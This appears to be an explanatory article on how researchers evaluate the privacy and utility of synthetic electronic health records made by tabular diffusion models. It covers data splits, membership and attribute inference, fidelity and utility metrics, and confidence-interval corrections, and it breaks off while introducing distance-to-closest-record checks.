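# Privacy and utility of synthetic patient records made by diffusion models: how the trade-off is evaluated

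## Synthetic patient records, diffusion models and how a test is set up

An electronic health record (EHR) is the data a care provider stores about a patient, including diagnoses, tests, drugs, demographics and visits. A synthetic EHR has the same columns, filled with plausible values, but describes no real person. It is produced by a generator, a model trained on real records that creates new rows by random sampling. Researchers can then use the synthetic table where they would otherwise have needed the real one. Since about 2023, many generators for patient data have been diffusion models, which are best known for making images. The more faithfully such a model reproduces the statistics of real patients, the more useful its rows tend to be, and the more they may reveal about the individuals whose records it was trained on.

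Synthetic records are in demand mostly because real ones are hard to get. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) cites waits of many months, as well as studies in which researchers requested the patient-level data behind published papers, with success rates from 0% to 58%. Synthetic versions of some large datasets are already available, including COVID-19 data from the US National Institutes of Health, French hospital and insurance claims, and Israel's registry of live births. Another motive is the scarcity of data on rare conditions. *Guided Discrete Diffusion for Electronic Health Record Generation* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims to generate extra records for these conditions, where there are too few real patients to train a prediction model well.

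The older way to share records is de-identification, deleting or blurring details that point to a person. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) lists the 18 kinds of identifier that a US hospital removes under one standard method, from names and phone numbers to exact dates and at least the last two digits of the five-digit ZIP code (postal code). The details that remain may include quasi-identifiers, such as sex, age or a diagnosis code, which identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. *An Approach to Reducing Information Loss and Achieving Diversity of Sensitive Attributes* quotes estimates that gender, ZIP code and date of birth together single out 63% (Golle, 2006) or 87% (Sweeney, 2000) of Americans. Those estimates do not apply to a hospital table properly de-identified by the US method, which leaves at most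 the year of birth and the first three ZIP digits.

Medical details can also identify a patient, though, and researchers need them. The clinical dataset in *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility* no longer had names or record numbers, but the referring hospital alone singled out 27.71% of the people in it, the primary diagnosis 17.75%, and the two together up to 94%. In an example from *Enabling Genomic-Phenomic Association Discovery without Sacrificing Anonymity*, an attacker knows that "Alice" has atrial fibrillation and hypertension. Only one row in the de-identified table has both codes, so the attacker learns from that row that she also has a code for systemic lupus.

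To identify a patient whose record is unique in a table, an attacker still needs an outside source that links that combination of details to a name. Hallaj and colleagues consider re-identification by outsiders very unlikely. Pilgram and colleagues distinguish vulnerability, which is a property of the data, from risk, which also depends on how likely anyone is to attack. The tests in the following sections measure vulnerability.

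A synthetic table can still reveal information about real patients, and Pilgram and colleagues call it naive to conclude that the privacy problem is gone just because no row belongs to a real patient. If the generator fits its training records too closely, it can produce rows arbitrarily close to real ones, and an attacker can use them to learn about real people.

### Adding noise to a record and removing it

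Hospitals keep their records in multiple linked tables, but most generators start from a single flat table. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) built the public diabetes dataset in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* from a database of 41 linked tables covering 130 US hospitals. They reduced it to one table with 55 columns and one row per hospital stay.

In an invented example, a hospital has done the same for 20,000 diabetes patients, using a table with one row per patient and 40 columns. The table is mixed-type, meaning that some columns hold numbers, such as age or HbA1c (a blood measure of glucose control), and others hold categories, such as sex, type of admission or whether a certain diagnosis is present. One of the patients, Ines, is 71, has type 1 diabetes and sarcoidosis (a rare inflammatory disease), and was transferred from a small rural hospital. Her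 HbA1c is higher than that of 93% of the other patients.

For some years the usual generator for such data was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes fake records while a second network learns to spot them. *Synthesizing Mixed-type Electronic Health Records using Diffusion Models* (Ceritli, Ghosheh and colleagues, 2023) and *EHRDiff* (Yuan, Zhou and Yu, 2023) both attribute their move away from GANs to unstable training, which can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of patient. A diffusion model instead trains a single network to restore real records that have been corrupted by a known procedure. Most tabular versions follow the procedure in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

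The spoiling, or forward process, runs in $T$ small steps. Write $x_0$ for a real record whose columns are all numbers on a common scale. At each step $t$ the procedure shrinks the record slightly and adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a fresh draw from the standard bell curve for each column. The numbers $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, set how much noise each step adds, and the developer fixes them in advance. The shrinking keeps the total spread from growing. After two steps, for example, the accumulated noise has variance $(1-\beta_2)\beta_1+\beta_2$, which equals $1-(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)$. The same pattern holds for any number of steps, so nobody has to run them one by one. With $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to step $t$,

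$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Near the start, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the record is almost intact. By the last step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 and the record is nearly pure noise.

For example, Ines's HbA1c is higher than 93% of the others, which puts it at about 1.5 on a standard bell curve. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$ and the noise drawn for this column is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.436 × (−0.5), or about 1.13.

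Now comes the training. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the whole noisy row and the step number $t$, and its output is a guess at the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over training records, steps and draws of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\rVert^2$$

If the network's guess for the noise in Ines's HbA1c is −0.3 instead of −0.5, this column adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error. Solving the previous equation for $x_0$ turns the guess at the noise into a guess at the clean value, here (1.13 + 0.436 × 0.3) / 0.9, or about 1.40, against a true value of 1.5. The network can guess well only by using the other columns. Type 1 diabetes, a long stay and a high insulin dose all make a high HbA1c more likely, so training encodes these relations between columns in the network's weights.

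To generate a patient, the developer draws a row of pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network backwards through the steps:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. Each pass subtracts part of this estimated noise, in an amount set by $c_t$, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $\sigma_t z$, so two runs from the same starting point give different patients. After the last pass, the developer converts the numbers back to years, percentages and days.

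The synthetic rows can reveal information about Ines only through the network's weights, because no step of this process looks up a stored record. Under a squared-error loss, the best possible guess is an average over all the training records that could have produced the noisy row. With heavy noise, thousands of patients' records could have produced it and the average is anonymous, but with light noise, perhaps only Ines's could have. A network with enough capacity and training time may then fit her row in particular. This is one way memorization can occur, meaning that a generator reproduces training records or details that only they contain.

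### Tables that mix numbers and categories

Gaussian noise makes sense for HbA1c but little sense for sex or admission type, where a value halfway between two categories means nothing. *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses different kinds of noise for numerical and categorical columns. For numerical columns, it first applies a quantile transformation, which turns each value's rank into a position on a bell curve. This is where Ines's 1.5 came from. It then uses the Gaussian diffusion process described above.

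For a categorical column with $K$ possible values, the noise is random resampling. At each step the value stays as it is with probability $1-\beta_t$, and otherwise the procedure draws a new one, with all $K$ categories equally likely. After $t$ steps the distribution is

$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \mathrm{Cat}\left(x_t;\ \bar\alpha_t x_0 + \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{K}\right),$$

where $x_0$ is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the true category. Say admission type has four values and Ines's is "transfer". At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$ her noisy row still reads "transfer" with a probability of about 86%, and each of the other three types has a little under 5%. By the last step all four are about equally likely.

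One network handles both kinds of column. For the numbers it outputs estimates of the noise, and for each categorical column it outputs probabilities for the original category. The loss adds the squared error for the numbers to an average over the $C$ categorical columns:

$$L_{\text{TabDDPM}} = L_{\text{num}} + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} L_i$$

Each $L_i$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities for the previous, less noisy step are from the correct ones. Noise is added to each column independently, but the network processes the full row, so it can preserve the dependence between diagnosis and drug. If the table has an outcome to predict, such as readmission, TabDDPM generates rows for each outcome class separately. Ceritli and colleagues were the first to apply the model to mixed-type patient records.

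Researchers have to decide how to handle missing values before any of this starts. Hospital data often have many of them. In the table of Strack and colleagues, for example, weight was missing for 97% of stays. A common choice is to treat "missing" as one more category.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space*, object that two separate noise processes make it hard to capture how numbers and categories occur together. Their model, TabSyn, gets rid of the mixture before the diffusion begins. An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to encode a row and then restore it, turns every column into a short vector of continuous numbers and passes these vectors through a transformer, which relates the columns to one another. The result is a point $z_0$ in what researchers call a latent space. There, Gaussian noise suits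 every coordinate:

$$z_t = z_0 + \sigma(t)\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma(t) = t$$

The diffusion model learns to generate new points in this space, and the decoder turns each point back into a row of numbers and categories. Zhang and colleagues prove that noise that grows linearly with time gives the smallest approximation error in the reverse process. In practice, TabSyn needs fewer than 20 reverse steps, while Kotelnikov and colleagues recommend trying 100 or 1,000 for TabDDPM. The autoencoder and the diffusion model both learn from the same patients, so both are a privacy concern.

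Four other models recur in the evaluations:

- ClavaDDPM, by Pang, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2024), in *ClavaDDPM*, generates several linked tables, for instance patients and their visits, by giving related rows a shared cluster label that guides the generation of the child table.
- TabDiff, by Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TabDiff*, hides categories behind a "masked" value instead of resampling them, treats time as continuous and learns a separate noise schedule for each column.
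- EHRDiff, the model of Yuan and colleagues, scales every feature to the range from 0 to 1 and treats it as a real number, diagnosis codes included.
- EHR-D3PM, the model of Han and colleagues, works on long lists of medical codes marked present or absent, and a classifier can steer it towards patients with a chosen condition without retraining.

Newer designs are still compared with older ones. For example, *CDMD* (September 2026) compares a mixed-type diffusion model with TabDDPM, TabSyn and TabDiff.

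### Splitting the records

Suppose the invented hospital has picked a generator. It must not train on all 20,000 patients, because then it would have no real patients left to compare with. It divides them at random:

| Records | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,000 | The generator learns from these |
| Held-out | 8,000 | Real patients the generator has never processed, for comparison |
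| Reference | 4,000 | Real records that an assumed attacker may use |
| Synthetic | 8,000 | The generator's output |

Ines is among the 8,000 training patients.

Researchers use the held-out records to measure both utility and privacy. To measure utility, they train a prediction model on synthetic data and test it on real patients whose records the generator has not learned from. To measure leakage, they use the held-out records as a baseline. Some synthetic rows will resemble Ines simply because many patients do. To tell whether the resemblance reveals anything about her own record, researchers need to know how closely synthetic rows resemble comparable patients who were never in the training data.

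An attacker usually knows something about the population, perhaps from another hospital's data, so a fair test gives the attacker some reference records. These have to be a separate group. If they included the held-out patients, the attacker could look those patients up and rule them out as training patients, and the test would report leakage that has nothing to do with the generator. The attacker in this example has fairly few reference records, at 4,000. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker about 70,000 from the public diabetes dataset.

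The invented table has one row per patient, so randomly splitting the rows also splits the patients. If it had one row per visit, the same patient could end up in both groups. Suppose Ines had three stays, with two in the training set and one in the held-out set. The held-out row lists her sex, type 1 diabetes and sarcoidosis, but the test treats it as the record of someone outside the training data. An attack that flags this row has correctly detected that Ines is in the training data, yet the test counts a false positive, so the measured leakage is too low. The usefulness score is also distorted, because a prediction model tested on further visits by familiar patients will probably look more accurate than it would on new patients. Putting all of a patient's visits in the same group avoids both problems.

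This happens with real data, such as the public diabetes table, which has 101,766 hospital stays, including several for some patients. Strack and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay because their statistics required independent observations. They also dropped stays that ended in death or a transfer to a hospice, which left 69,984 stays. Zamanlooy and colleagues describe each row as a patient. They removed the identifier columns and sampled rows at random from more than 100,000, so stays by one person could fall on both sides of the split. They state that their attacks test whether a particular row was in the training data, so the diabetes results don't directly tell a hospital whether a patient's stays could be detected there. If the overlap had any effect, it probably made the attacks look weaker than they were.

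A single run is also weak evidence, because training and sampling are both random. Zamanlooy and colleagues trained between three and ten generators for each combination of model and dataset. Pilgram and colleagues convened a panel of thirteen privacy experts, which recommends testing several synthetic tables from a given trained generator and reporting the results, including how much they vary. These results apply only to that generator. If the hospital passes the test and then retrains on all 20,000 patients to get better synthetic records, the records it releases come from an untested model.

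### What the hospital releases and what the attacker has

The hospital can publish only the synthetic table, or it can also release the trained generator so that others can draw as many rows as they like. A black-box test fits the first case and uses only the released synthetic records, usually with reference records for comparison, while a white-box test also uses the trained model. Access to the model makes a substantial difference for diffusion models, because someone who has the weights and a copy of Ines's record can add known noise to it, run the network and compute the loss that training minimized. An unusually low loss suggests that her record was in the training data. An attacker who has only the table can estimate this loss only indirectly.

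The number of synthetic rows also affects privacy, because each row is another sample from a distribution learned from the training patients' records. Zamanlooy and colleagues found that attacks on the output became more successful as the synthetic table grew relative to the training set. The invented hospital releases 8,000 rows, the same number it trained on.

The next step is to decide what the attacker knows about the target. In the strictest version, the attacker has all 40 of Ines's values and wants to know only whether the hospital used them. A weaker attacker, such as a neighbour or employer, knows her age, her sex and roughly when she was in hospital. Pilgram's panel wants tests to start from quasi-identifiers like these. It leaves the choice of which columns qualify to the organization that holds the data, which may decide that every column does.

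What the attacker knows about the generator is a separate assumption. In their standard set-up, Zamanlooy and colleagues give the attacker the model's architecture and training settings, even in the black-box case. With these and the reference records, the attacker can train shadow models, which are copies of the generator whose training members are known, and use them to learn how members differ from non-members. Zamanlooy and colleagues also tested weaker attackers, with the wrong settings, few shadow models or distorted reference data, and many of the attacks still worked. A hospital that counts on keeping its settings secret therefore has a weak defence. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output, is attractive partly because it requires no guess about the attacker.

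### Membership, attributes and identity

An attacker can want several different things from the synthetic table, and a generator may resist one attack while failing another.

Membership inference means deciding whether a known person's record was in the training data. For example, an attacker who has Ines's record tries to determine whether it was one of the 8,000. The harm from a correct answer depends on what membership reveals. If the attacker did not know that Ines was ill, learning that she was in a diabetes dataset discloses her diagnosis. But the held-out patients in this test also have diabetes, so the test measures whether an attacker can tell training patients from other diabetic patients of the same hospital. If the hospital chose the 8,000 at random, being one of them reveals little about a patient already known to have diabetes.

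Pilgram's panel concluded from this that membership disclosure should be evaluated only where the attacker would learn something new about people from the same population. This would be the case if, for example, the training patients had all taken part in a trial of treatment for alcohol dependence. Zamanlooy and colleagues instead use membership inference as a general audit, because a successful attack can be used to build more damaging ones. The two positions are compatible if the audit is read as a test of whether a generator has retained something about individuals. It has if its output can be used to tell members from non-members, whether or not membership itself is sensitive.

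Attribute inference means using the synthetic data to guess an unknown, sensitive value of a known person. For example, a colleague who knows Ines's age, sex and type of diabetes might try to find out whether she has ever been diagnosed with depression. A correct guess is not necessarily leakage. If 80% of synthetic women of her age have high blood pressure, the colleague can guess that Ines has it too and will probably be right, but the guess would be just as good if she had never been a patient at the hospital. Medical research looks for such patterns, and a synthetic table that hid them would be useless. Leakage here means the extra accuracy that comes from her record having been in the training set, so the test needs the same guesses for held-out patients as a baseline. The panel agreed on such a baseline and added that whether accurate predictions about people outside the data are acceptable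 is a question for a broader ethical framework.

Re-identification means linking a synthetic record to a real person. The idea comes from de-identified tables, where every row belongs to a real person and the attacker only has to find out who. Pilgram and colleagues doubt that it carries over directly, because a synthetic row does not belong to anyone. Something similar can still happen. Suppose one of the 8,000 synthetic rows shows a 71-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and sarcoidosis who was transferred from a small rural hospital. A former nurse there recognizes Ines and reads the other columns as her medical history. If the generator copied Ines's record, the nurse has learned her real history. If it combined common and rare values by chance, the nurse now believes false things about her. The nurse cannot tell which happened, but the hospital that holds Ines's real record can, by comparing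 it with the synthetic row.

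## Measuring whether the synthetic records are useful

Fidelity is how closely the statistics of a synthetic table match those of the real data. Utility is how well the table works in place of real records for a researcher's task. The two usually rise together, but a table can do well on one and badly on the other.

Achterberg, Haas and Spruit (2024), in *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records*, trained two generators, neither of them a diffusion model, on the diagnosis histories of 18,245 patients with ischemic heart disease. A model trained on one generator's output to predict death in hospital scored 0.56 on real patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on real records scored 0.57. The similar scores are weak evidence of utility because even the real records barely supported the task. A classifier could tell the same generator's histories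 from real ones with 83% accuracy, and the other generator's with 89%, largely because the synthetic patients were too similar to one another.

Tao, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* that a synthetic table can also match the real data almost perfectly and still give a wrong answer about a rare treatment. Suppose 1% of the invented hospital's patients take a drug that has no effect on HbA1c, and the generator gets everything right except that it makes HbA1c one point lower in those patients. The share of patients who fit any given description, however detailed, then differs by at most one percentage point between the real and synthetic data. But a researcher studying the drug will find a benefit that doesn't exist. If the drug were even rarer, the two tables would match more closely, but the error in its estimated effect would be just as large.

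### Comparing the statistics

Two random samples of real patients also differ a little, so a fidelity score needs a baseline. Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, compute every score a second time with the real training records in place of the synthetic ones. The invented hospital can do the same by comparing its 8,000 synthetic rows with the 8,000 held-out patients, then comparing the training patients with the same held-out group. A generator that copied its training records would match this baseline exactly, so good fidelity is not evidence of privacy.

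The simplest measures compare one column at a time. If 12% of held-out patients and 10% of synthetic ones have a diagnosis of depression, the error is two percentage points. For a numerical column, a common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, used both measures to compare five GANs on records from two US medical centres. They added a deliberately crude generator that draws each column separately and so ignores relationships between columns, such as that between sex and pregnancy. It matched the single columns better than any of the GANs, but came last or near last on almost every other measure of usefulness. Column comparisons can therefore reveal that a generator is bad, but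 are not enough to show that its records are useful.

The next step is to compare pairs of columns. Yan and colleagues calculate the correlation between every two columns in the real and synthetic tables, then average the absolute differences between the tables. A table with 40 columns has 780 pairs. But correlations capture only straight-line relations between two columns. A drug that makes readmission less likely in younger patients and more likely in older ones may have no correlation with readmission.

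Predicting each column from all the others can detect relations among columns. To check insulin use, for example, the hospital trains one model on real training records and another on synthetic records to predict it from the other 39 columns, then tests both on held-out patients. If the first scores 0.85 and the second 0.65, the generator has lost much of the connection between insulin use and the rest of the record. Repeating this for every column shows which ones are affected, although the scores for rare diagnoses will be noisy.

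Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows at once. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that equals 1 for two identical rows and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. With $x, x'$ for random real rows and $y, y'$ for random synthetic ones,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar rows are within the real and synthetic tables with how similar they are across the two. It is zero when the underlying distributions are identical and, with the usual Gaussian kernel, only then. The result depends on how quickly the kernel falls off with distance, and a value such as 0.003 means little without a baseline from comparing real data with real data. The value also doesn't show how the synthetic records differ from the real ones.

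Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, designed a pair of measures to separate two kinds of failure, unrealistic patients and missing ones. They first map the rows into a space where typical patients lie near the centre of a sphere and unusual ones near its edge. Let $S_r^\alpha$ be the smallest region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the real distribution, and $S_g^\beta$ the smallest that contains a share $\beta$ of the generator's. Then

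$$P_\alpha = \Pr(\text{synthetic row} \in S_r^\alpha), \qquad R_\beta = \Pr(\text{real row} \in S_g^\beta).$$

Here $P_\alpha$ is alpha-precision and $R_\beta$ is beta-recall. The ideal values are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ themselves, not 1. If only 70% of synthetic patients fall in the region that holds the most typical 90% of real ones, too many are odd. If 99% do, the generator makes too few unusual patients. A generator that produces only a few common types leaves many real patients uncovered, which lowers beta-recall. To get a single number, Alaa and colleagues average the gap over all values of $\alpha$:

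$$IP_\alpha = 1 - 2\int_0^1 |P_\alpha - \alpha|\,d\alpha,$$

and likewise for beta-recall, so that 1 is perfect.

Such scores are less dependable than they look. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested these two measures and ten similar ones on simple made-up data where the right answer was known. In one test, the two datasets differed completely in one column and agreed in many others, and every measure failed. A table with a badly wrong HbA1c column could therefore still get a good score. The meaning of a score also depends on the number of columns. In some of the tests with 64 columns, an averaged alpha-precision of about 0.5 was the best possible result, while with fewer columns it meant poor data. Räisä and colleagues conclude that the measures can help to compare generators, if used with care, but that none can establish whether a generator is good. *Enhanced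 Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes two replacements and reports how they perform on the same tests.

A more direct approach is to train a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones. The hospital mixes its 8,000 held-out records with the 8,000 synthetic ones, trains on part of the mixture and tests on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier does no better than chance, but this may only be because it was too weak. High accuracy needs checking because it may have a trivial cause. If real ages are whole numbers and synthetic ones have decimals, the classifier can be right every time, and rounding the synthetic ages fixes the problem. Achterberg and colleagues recommend plotting the classifier's scores as well as reporting the average. In their own data, the plots showed synthetic patients bunched together in one part of the real range.

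### Training on synthetic records and testing on real ones

The standard test of utility is to use the synthetic records as an outside researcher would, for example to predict which diabetes patients will be readmitted within 30 days.

1. The hospital trains a prediction model on the 8,000 synthetic patients, making every choice of settings from synthetic data alone, as an outsider would have to.
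2. It trains the same type of model, with the same amount of tuning, on the 8,000 real training patients.
3. It applies both models to the 8,000 held-out patients.
4. It compares the two scores.

A common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen readmitted patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted. Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose the model trained on real records scores 0.74 and the one trained on synthetic records scores 0.71. The 0.71 should be judged against the 0.74, because readmission is hard to predict even from real records. The model trained on synthetic records improves on guessing by 0.21, about 88% of the 0.24 improvement from real records. The hospital then repeats the test with several synthetic tables. If the resulting models score between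 0.70 and 0.72, the loss is small but consistent.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If 20% of synthetic patients are readmitted but only 12% of real ones, a model trained on the synthetic table may rank patients well and still overstate everyone's risk. The hospital should therefore also compare predicted risks with actual rates. Yan and colleagues also count how many of the 20 or 25 most important columns are the same in the model trained on synthetic records and the one trained on real records.

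Evaluators also run the test in reverse, training a model on real records and testing it on synthetic ones, to check whether the synthetic patients fit their outcome labels. This version can give a bad generator a high score. If the generator produces only textbook cases, their outcomes are easy to predict, and the model may score higher on them than on real patients.

### Adding synthetic records to real ones

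Data augmentation, which adds synthetic records to a training set that is too small, requires a different comparison. It is useful if a model trained on both real and synthetic records performs better on real patients than one trained on the real records alone. Synthetic records that work well as a replacement for real data may not improve the model if they only repeat information already in the real records.

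Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, argue that this is the usual result when the generator learns from the records it is meant to supplement. It may smooth the prediction model a little, but it has no new information about patients the data cover poorly. They cite studies that found at best modest gains over simple methods, such as repeating the rare cases. The hospital should therefore include one of these methods in the comparison. If the real records alone give 0.740, repeating rare cases gives 0.748 and adding synthetic ones gives 0.749, the generator has contributed almost nothing beyond what repetition achieves.

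Synthetic data can be more useful when the diffusion model learns from outside data. In one case that Kulynych and colleagues describe, researchers trained diffusion models on external collections of medical images, including unlabelled ones from the setting where the classifier would be used. Adding the synthetic images to the classifier's training data made it more consistent across demographic groups and more accurate at new sites. To confirm such a gain, a hospital needs labelled data from real patients in the target population, and a shortage of such data is often why it wanted to add synthetic data. Data from a few hundred patients may be enough for testing even where training would take thousands.

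### Impossible patients, rare patients and the order of events

Most of these scores are averages over rows or columns, so a fault that affects few patients barely changes them. In Yan and colleagues' benchmark, more than half of the patients that one GAN gave a prostate cancer diagnosis were female. If 1% of the rows have that diagnosis, the error affects about one row in 200. Yan and colleagues found it by listing diagnoses that occur in only one sex in the real data and counting how often they appeared in the other sex in the synthetic data. Similar rules can check that systolic blood pressure is higher than diastolic. The real table should go through the same checks, since real records contain errors too. *Demonstrating an approach for evaluating synthetic geospatial and temporal epidemiologic data utility*, a comparison based on more than 1.8 million US coronavirus tests, mentions a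 hospital stay recorded as about −44,000 days in the real data.

Average scores can also hide missing rare diseases. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 held-out patients have sarcoidosis, but the generator never produces it. The sarcoidosis column is then off by one percentage point, which adds only 0.025 points to the average error over 40 columns. The readmission score hardly changes either, because these patients are 1% of the test set. The hospital has to score them separately. Even then, if 12 of the 80 were readmitted, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.17.

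There is evidence that synthetic data are less accurate for small groups. In the coronavirus data, synthetic and original results were similar for the whole population and for heavily tested ZIP codes, but notably less similar for ZIP codes with few tests. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* also reports less accurate values for rare categories, and warns that generators may understate the differences between patients. Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, want every report to include results for subgroups.

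Synthetic longitudinal records, which follow a patient over time, can also get the order of events wrong. Shuffling every patient's visits would leave the total number of each diagnosis unchanged, but might put kidney failure before the diabetes that caused it. Achterberg and colleagues compare how often each diagnosis occurs at each position in the history. They use a recurrent neural network, which reads events in sequence, as the real-or-synthetic classifier, and they also test whether a model trained on synthetic histories can predict a real patient's next diagnosis. To compare two histories of different lengths, they align them with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit the other. Records with dates also need a separate comparison of the gaps between visits.

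### Confidence intervals and false positives

Medical researchers often want to estimate a quantity in a population, such as average HbA1c or the effect of a drug, and to state how certain the estimate is. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reproducing the result of the real data from drawing valid conclusions about the population. A synthetic table can reproduce the result but still lead to invalid conclusions about the population, because standard statistical software treats every row as a newly observed patient.

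Take the average HbA1c, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The generator learned from $n$ real patients, whose own average differs from the population's by chance, with variance $1.6^2/n$. Drawing $m$ synthetic rows adds a variance of $1.6^2/m$. The software sees only the second part, so even with an ideal generator its standard error is too small and needs the correction

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{m}{n}}.$$

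With 8,000 real and 8,000 synthetic patients, the correction raises the standard error from 0.018 to 0.025. Without it, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 83% of the time, and a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 17%. Releasing 80,000 synthetic rows makes this worse. The uncorrected interval becomes about a third as wide but contains the true value about 45% of the time, because the information still comes from only 8,000 real patients.

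The correction falls short for deep generators, which are not ideal. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) treated 45,222 census records as a population, drew 200 samples of 5,000 records, and made a synthetic table from each sample. With a conventional statistical generator, 83.5% of the intervals for average age contained the true value, almost exactly what the formula implies, and the correction raised this to 95%. With CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, the correction raised the share only from 12% to 13%.

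A neural network adds errors of its own, which shrink more slowly than sampling error as the data grow. In a simulation by Decruyenaere and colleagues, CTGAN's standard error for average age was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000. They did not test diffusion models but expect the same problem, because these are also trained to meet one overall criterion, not to be accurate for every quantity a researcher might estimate. Tao and colleagues provide some direct evidence from TabDDPM, a diffusion model, which they trained ten times on the same data, drawing ten tables from each trained model. The estimated treatment effects were closer to the real-data estimate than those from CTGAN, but still differed from it systematically. Widening the confidence interval to allow only for random error does not remove this bias.

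Some methods give valid intervals in narrower settings. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) describes one for tables with only categorical variables, built from counts that the data holder selects beforehand. For deep generators, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports finding no earlier strategy that guaranteed valid inference, and aims to provide one for a single synthetic table. Until a hospital has shown that such a method works for its generator and the analysis in question, a p-value from its synthetic table is only a reason to repeat the analysis on real records.

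### Choosing measures for a purpose

| Intended use | Most informative test | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching or exploring | Coverage of the full range of patients | Checks for impossible records |
| Building a prediction model | Train on synthetic, test on real, for that outcome | Accuracy of predicted risks; subgroup scores |
| Augmentation | Real plus synthetic against real alone | A simple method of repeating rare cases |
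| Estimating an effect | Estimates and intervals against the real-data analysis | Confirmation on real records |
| Testing software | Correct formats, ranges and missing values | Little else |

Yan and colleagues showed that a generator's ranking depends heavily on what the records are for. They weighted their measures, including privacy, differently for each of three uses. Of the six generators, a crude one that draws each column separately ranked first at both medical centres for testing software systems, but for developing medical AI it ranked fifth at one centre and last at the other.

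A hospital that publishes synthetic records for general use cannot test every analysis in advance. Kulynych and colleagues point out that good results on the tested analyses guarantee little about others, except in a few cases where the analyses are mathematically related. If the hospital knew which analysis a researcher wanted, it could often run that analysis itself and share the result instead.

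An averaged utility score makes this harder to see. Suppose a generator scores 0.98 for single columns, 0.97 for correlations, 0.95 for readmission, 0.96 for the real-or-synthetic test and 0.40 for patients with sarcoidosis. Its average is 0.85, the same as for a generator that scores 0.85 on everything, but only the second is useful for studying sarcoidosis. The average also depends on which measures are included. Nanevski and colleagues used 13 measures of fidelity and one of utility, so in a plain average of all 14, a complete failure at prediction would lower the score by at most a fourteenth. Yan and colleagues averaged ranks instead, which discards the size of the differences, and a generator can rank first without being good enough for any of the uses in the table.

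## Distance checks between synthetic and real records, and what they miss

The most common privacy check for a synthetic table measures how close its rows are to real records. If the generator has copied Ines's record, one of the 8,000 synthetic rows will be identical or nearly identical to it, and a computer can find that row in minutes. Companies that sell synthetic data and researchers who design generators both use such checks. Yao, Krčo and colleagues report in *The DCR Delusion* (2025) that the privacy claims for several diffusion models, including TabDDPM, ClavaDDPM and TabDiff, are based only on distance checks.

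### Distances, ratios and identical matches

The distance to closest record (DCR) is the distance from a record in one dataset to its nearest neighbour in another. For a synthetic record $s$ and the training records $T$,

$$\mathrm{DCR}(s,T)=\min_{x\in T} d(s,x).$$

For mixed-type tables, the distance $d$ is usually the sum of the scaled differences in the numerical columns plus the number of categorical columns that don't match.

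The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides this distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record. With $x_{(1)}$ and $x_{(2)}$ for the nearest and second-nearest,

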